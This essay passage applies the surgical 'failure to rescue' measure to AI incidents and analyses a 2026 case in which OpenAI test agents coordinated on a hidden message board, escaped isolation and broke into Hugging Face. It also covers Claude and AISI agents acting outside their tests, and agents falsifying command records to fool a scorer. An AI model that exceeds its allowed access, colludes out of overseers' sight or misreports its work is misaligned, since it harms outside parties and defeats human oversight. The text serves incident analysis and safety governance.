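The best reply is that developers often haven't looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and disclosed them in July. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered the fourth incident, from January,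 only in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The January transcript had recorded the break-in, so a routine check could have found it months earlier. The daily checks in the Dutch pancreatic trial worked the same way. People also still notice many problems that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

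However, models that believe they are in a simulation have little reason to hide a break-in, so the Anthropic cases are almost no evidence of how easily a developer would catch one that hid it. The review also relied on Claude to check Claude's transcripts. And finding an incident seven months later is useful for learning but is not rescue. This premise is the weakest of the four, because better searching helps only as long as incidents leave evidence that reviewers can read, and AISI's results suggest that this is becoming less certain.

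### 4. A response can work

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can respond to an incident in many ways. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, limiting how much a model can produce per hour, removing features, forbidding risky uses and shutting the model down. None of these works once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anybody with a copy can run it and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan for this reason, calling such restrictions "largely unenforceable". Theft of the weights would have the same effect as publishing them.

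*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that openly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer could have switched it off. Matias and Zhang propose independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents as well as the leading companies. Reporting would help others prepare, but it wouldn't contain the worm.

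Most large deployments of open models run on cloud companies' computers. Those companies could identify the customer and shut down the service even if the model's developer can't. This wouldn't help against a worm on ordinary people's devices.

Control over the model isn't always enough either. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a user who gets a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Disabling the account works if the company acts before the user has the design. Once the design is circulating, the company has failed to contain that case, though it can still stop the next person from obtaining one.

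AISI's response to its own incident is more encouraging. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its security tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It then tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and rethought how it designs tests, and by October it had resumed most of the work. An organisation that controls its systems can evidently stop them and make changes. But AISI paused the tests after the agents had acted against people, so its response mostly served to prevent the next incident.

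Even where all four premises hold, the conclusion needs more support. The premises establish that rescue is possible and sometimes necessary, but not that it deserves money now spent on prevention.

### Differences between organisations and total harm

In his speech, Gawande credited the great historical fall in surgical deaths to specialisation, better planning and technology that reduced the risk of things going wrong, though people who quote the speech for its slogan tend to leave this out. In his account, prevention made surgery much safer everywhere, and differences in rescue explained why some hospitals were still safer than others.

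A made-up example shows how both can be true. Ten AI developers each have 100 incidents a year. The best fails to contain 10 of them, the worst 30 and the average developer 20, so there are 200 uncontained incidents in total. The developers differ only in rescue, and if they all matched the best, the total would fall to 100. Suppose instead that a new training method cut every developer's incidents by the same proportion as misbehaviour fell in Anthropic's sandbox tests, from 39 to 3.1. With no improvement in rescue, about 16 uncontained incidents would remain. As with hospitals, comparing the ten developers would not have revealed this option.

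Halving either the number of incidents or the share that developers fail to contain would halve the number of uncontained incidents, so it matters which is easier to halve. A ranking of organisations doesn't show this, but it does show that a better result is achievable, because some organisations already achieve it. This is an advantage of the hospital research. There is no equivalent ranking of AI developers, and a reliable one would be hard to produce with only a handful of leading companies.

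Moving money from prevention to rescue also assumes that the two are separate. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), based on discussions among experts, treats them as connected because monitoring incidents provides the evidence for deciding which uses and behaviours to prohibit. AISI's new internet controls came about in much this way. Cutting prevention to pay for rescue would waste some of the lessons learned from rescue.

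### One very large failure

Hospital researchers compute failure-to-rescue rates over thousands of patients. One patient's death does not cause the others to die, and hospitals can learn from it. But some of the AI failures people worry about most would happen once and affect everybody.

A rate is a poor measure of such events because it counts every failure equally. Suppose one developer fails to contain 10 of 1,000 incidents. Nine cost $1 million each and the tenth costs $10 billion. A second developer fails to contain 20 of 1,000, each costing $1 million. The second developer has twice the failure rate but about one five-hundredth of the damage. Hospitals avoid this problem because failure to rescue counts only deaths, which are all the same kind of outcome.

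A perfect record is also inconclusive. If a developer contained all of its last 200 incidents, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would still be about 1.5%. That rate may be acceptable for minor incidents, but it is far too high for incidents that could kill millions of people. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble the previous 200.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a related objection, that AI companies respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining a model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, understands crashes in such detail that it can keep fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. If the essay is right about AI companies, a long series of contained incidents could leave a company little better prepared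 for a severe one. When catastrophes are too harmful to learn from, the obvious alternative is to study near misses, as nuclear operators do. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that AI still has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

### Could rescue encourage risk?

O'Brien and colleagues, who held that "prevention is the best cure", worried that competition could tempt companies to play down risks before release and place "undue reliance" on fixing problems afterwards. In 2023 they considered the size of this effect unclear, since some companies had delayed releases for safety testing while others had rushed products out.

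The effect would not have to be large to matter. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents a year and fails to contain 20 of them. It invests in rescue, believes that its failure rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, and releases more ambitious systems that cause 150 incidents a year. It expects 15 to go uncontained. If its failure rate has fallen only to 15%, 22 or 23 will, and the public will be worse off even though rescue has improved. Since rescue is hard to test before a serious incident, overconfidence of this size seems quite possible.

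Gawande would probably say that taking more risk can be good when rescue improves. Surgeons operate on frail people partly because they can deal with the complications, and many patients are glad they do. His 87-year-old patient thought hard about the dangers before agreeing to surgery, and she stood to gain from it, whereas the people AISI's agents acted against had not agreed to any risk. When an AI company takes a larger risk because it trusts its ability to respond, much of the benefit goes to the company and its customers, while strangers may be harmed if the rescue fails.

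## Measuring rescue in AI incidents, and the OpenAI–Hugging Face case

An AI version of the surgical measure would be:

AI failure-to-rescue rate = failures of a stated kind that end in serious, irreversible harm ÷ all failures of that kind

Anyone calculating a failure-to-rescue rate for AI incidents first has to decide what counts as a failure. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, but two reviewers could probably agree on whether an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had reached the internet from a test that was meant to be offline. The calculation also requires a threshold for serious harm, a period within which the harm has to happen, and a rule about which organisation is answerable when several are involved.

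Counting incidents doesn't measure rescue, because a developer whose models get ten times as much use will probably have more incidents even if it handles each one better. Average time to detection is also misleading, because it leaves out failures that nobody ever detects. A developer that finds nine failures within an hour and never finds the tenth has an average of under an hour. An hour may also be too slow for one failure and much faster than necessary for another.

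If a developer detects 80% of its failures in time and contains 90% of those, it rescues 72% (0.80 × 0.90) and fails to rescue 28%. Perfect containment would still leave 20% unrescued, because staff can't contain what they haven't detected. The calculation assumes every detected failure reaches somebody who can act. If only half do, the developer rescues 36% (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90) and fails to rescue 64%.

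Some unrescued failures stop on their own without hurting anyone, so the share that ends in serious harm could be well below 28%. A developer could have a good rate partly through luck.

Better monitoring can also lower the rate without preventing any harm, as it can in hospitals. If a developer's recorded failures rise from 40 to 80 a year while ten still end in serious harm, the rate halves from 25% to 12.5%. Publishing both counts alongside the rate would make this easier to spot. Having an outside reviewer run the same search on a sample of each developer's records would be better.

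### Would reporting laws supply the numbers?

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. A shorter deadline gives other people more time to protect themselves, but it doesn't change which incidents get counted. SB 53's list of critical incidents consists largely of cases that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm. Reports of those cases would help with the numerator of a failure-to-rescue rate, but the denominator also includes failures that developers contained, which they mostly don't have to report.

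A draft bill dated 13 July 2026 has the same problem. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reports only for a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. It also exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The Hugging Face incident, which became public three days after the bill's date, began in a structured test.

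### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents in an isolated environment when the agents got onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model took part, and the research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

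METR and the research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. The investigators reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

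The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The time when Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises a longer report by Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known file to a shared OpenAI service that supplies software packages |
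| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and a message board develops |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
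| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocks out the service; responders find signs of a takeover, shut the service down and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems until its security team cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
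| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its own network, and it begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. A week after Hugging Face had stopped the agents responsible, OpenAI learned, partly by accident, that they were its own. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials during its internal investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the attacker had used them.

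### Where the accounts differ

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the intrusion and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the 19 July alert concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network, and that OpenAI saw no connection to Hugging Face at the time. A reader of the July statement alone could easily conclude that OpenAI had itself caught the attack on Hugging Face.

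Reuters had reported that OpenAI made the connection only several days after the intrusion. Smith notes in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* that OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" in the Reuters report without identifying them. OpenAI's August report, however, agrees with Reuters about the delay.

The accounts also differ slightly on dates. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI, while OpenAI's report gives 17 July. The start date depends on what counts as the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates it from 9 July, when the agents were preparing on other companies' systems, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face from 11 July.

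The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

Willison's timeline dates the start of the agents' misuse of the package service to 8 May, but OpenAI's later report traces the first file to 20 April. Wijk and colleagues also found an earlier message board, but it was only about five hours older than the main one used in July. Their review focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June.

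Even OpenAI's own timelines leave out the team's sighting in late May and the decision on 27 June not to stop the test, the two clearest chances to intervene before July. Both events are missing from the long table of key events at the end of the August technical report and from the 16-entry timeline in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The text of the report does describe them.

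### What OpenAI's staff missed

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been reading the agents' reasoning during the attack, even though many agents had written down that they were doing something wrong. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. OpenAI already had software to monitor models' written reasoning, but had used it mainly on models doing internal coding work, not on research tests like this one.

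Axios reports that the agents didn't alert OpenAI either, and that only a handful considered it. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of commands, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, but a false record could mislead a human investigator just as well.

The failure after the 27 June alert was of a different kind, because the monitoring worked. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the right test and discovered the message board, but on-call staff did not think the activity was serious enough to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that signs of hacking looked normal because ExploitGym asks models to hack software.

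On 5 July the responders took the problem more seriously but treated it as a compromised service that needed repair. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The repair had closed the known routes but had not changed how the agents behaved.

By then people at OpenAI had twice seen the message board, in late May and on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of agents communicating with each other were "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July outage. This was a failure of escalation, because the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

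OpenAI also had plenty of time. The agents first entered Hugging Face's systems about 46 days after the sighting in May, 14 days after the June alert and six days after responders opened the July incident. Stopping would have caused fairly little disruption, since this was an internal test with no customers depending on it. OpenAI failed to achieve a rescue even though it was much easier here than in the fast or well-hidden failures that worry many AI researchers.

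Containment was slow even after the final alert, which the monitoring tool raised at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Over the following hours, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It reported that it had shut down all work involving this family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

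### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did better, although it too was late to connect the evidence. According to noze, several of its security systems picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody raised the alert level as they should have, so the signs weren't connected during the attack. The intrusion began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

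Hugging Face used AI to sort its security alerts and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which it says took hours instead of days. At first, commercial AI models blocked much of the analysis because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. Open models make some AI failures harder to contain, but this one helped with the response.

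### Did anyone fail to rescue?

Whether this incident was a failed rescue depends on how serious harm is defined. The agents copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials. Hugging Face's later report, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, states that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets of test solutions, and that the only customer records they read were technical data linked to search queries. Nobody can reverse the copying of private data, but its seriousness is debatable. The incident would not count as a failed rescue if the threshold were ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but it clearly would if the threshold were entering another company's systems and copying private data.

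The time window matters just as much. Many surgical studies use a window of 30 days. If OpenAI had started one on 26 May, when its agents first reached the internet, it would have ended on 25 June with Hugging Face still unharmed, and the case would have counted as a success. For failures like this one, the window should probably stay open until the developer has shown that the behaviour has stopped.

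It is also unclear whether to count one failure for the whole incident or about 700, one for each agent that joined an attack. OpenAI also reported in July that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services, two of which they only read. A developer could change its rate severalfold by choosing a different unit.

Hugging Face and OpenAI need separate scores. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems after about two and a half days. If OpenAI got credit for that, a developer's record would look better when its agents attacked companies with good security teams.

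### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to its training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

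The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change because staff would need a good reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. If responders had paused the tests within 30 minutes of the alert on 19 July, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI is also writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must be involved, and who can pause a test or approve its restart. Unauthorised coordination between agents is one trigger for escalation. The rules address what went wrong in May and June fairly directly, but several were still in development in August.

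OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI had already improved its monitors using examples from this incident, so they should be good at recognising it. An extra day's warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had two weeks' warning in June.

### Was isolation the real fault?

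Many security specialists would start with prevention. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly familiar lessons from the incident, starting with isolating any system that executes code. Hugging Face's list of priorities begins with strict isolation around tests and ends with faster detection. If the test environment had been properly sealed, Hugging Face would not have needed rescue.

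OpenAI's actions support this view. After the incident, it initially blocked all outgoing network traffic from the research environment and removed the package service. It could have run at least some of its tests this way from the beginning, though this would have hindered research that needed software packages or web access.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. For example, the July repair was meant to improve isolation, but it lasted less than two days. A team that understood what the agents had been doing since May might have kept the tests offline for longer or redesigned them.

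Removing tasks that might be impossible, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, could also have removed much of the agents' motive to attack. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Training had made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended methods, including one that exploited a security flaw to copy the answer.

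After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT. This result comes from OpenAI's own test. Those safeguards might also interfere with measuring what a model can do at its most dangerous. But even a much smaller reduction would have made the attack less likely without anyone having to notice an alert.
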